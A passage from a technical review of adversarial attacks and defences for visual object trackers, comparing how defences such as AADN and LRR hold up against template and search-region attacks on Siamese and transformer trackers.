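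AADN's protection also transfers weakly to other trackers. Without retraining, it raised success under the IoU attack by 0.027 on SiamRPN, 0.023 on SiamMask and 0.019 on Ocean, an anchor-free tracker. The gain on SiamRPN++, the tracker used in training, was 0.119. AADN seems to have learned corrections that particularly suit SiamRPN++, although Wu and colleagues call its transferability excellent.

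### Transformer trackers and altered templates

Defences have been tested less on transformer trackers. The RTAA defence restored TransT to 56 per cent of its original success on OTB100, about the same as for the Siamese trackers. Chen and colleagues tested LRR on the transformer tracker ToMP-50 without adapting the attack to the defence. Under RTAA, LRR raised precision on OTB100 from 61.8 to 90.0 per cent and EAO on VOT2019 from 0.337 to 0.552. This version of RTAA was fairly weak, as in the SiamRPN++ test. Both ABBG and the version of RTAA from Ye and colleagues nearly disable transformer trackers, so they would be a harder test.

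The evidence for protecting the template is more encouraging. Wu and colleagues' template network adds only 0.27 milliseconds per frame. On clean video, success falls only from 0.695 to 0.672 on OTB100 and rises from 0.496 to 0.501 on LaSOT. Retraining CSA's generator on the defended tracker hardly helps the attacker, as success on OTB100 falls only to 0.650. On LaSOT, the defended tracker scores 0.489 under ordinary CSA and 0.471 under the retrained version.

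However, CSA is a fairly weak template attack. The dual-attention attack, which optimises the noise for each video, reduces the success of an unprotected SiamRPN++ on OTB100 to 0.252, less than half its score under CSA's template noise. An attacker could run the same optimisation through AADN, and because the template needs altering only once, the extra computation would matter little on recorded video. LRR does not directly protect against template attacks, because it rebuilds only the search region and takes its text description from the template.
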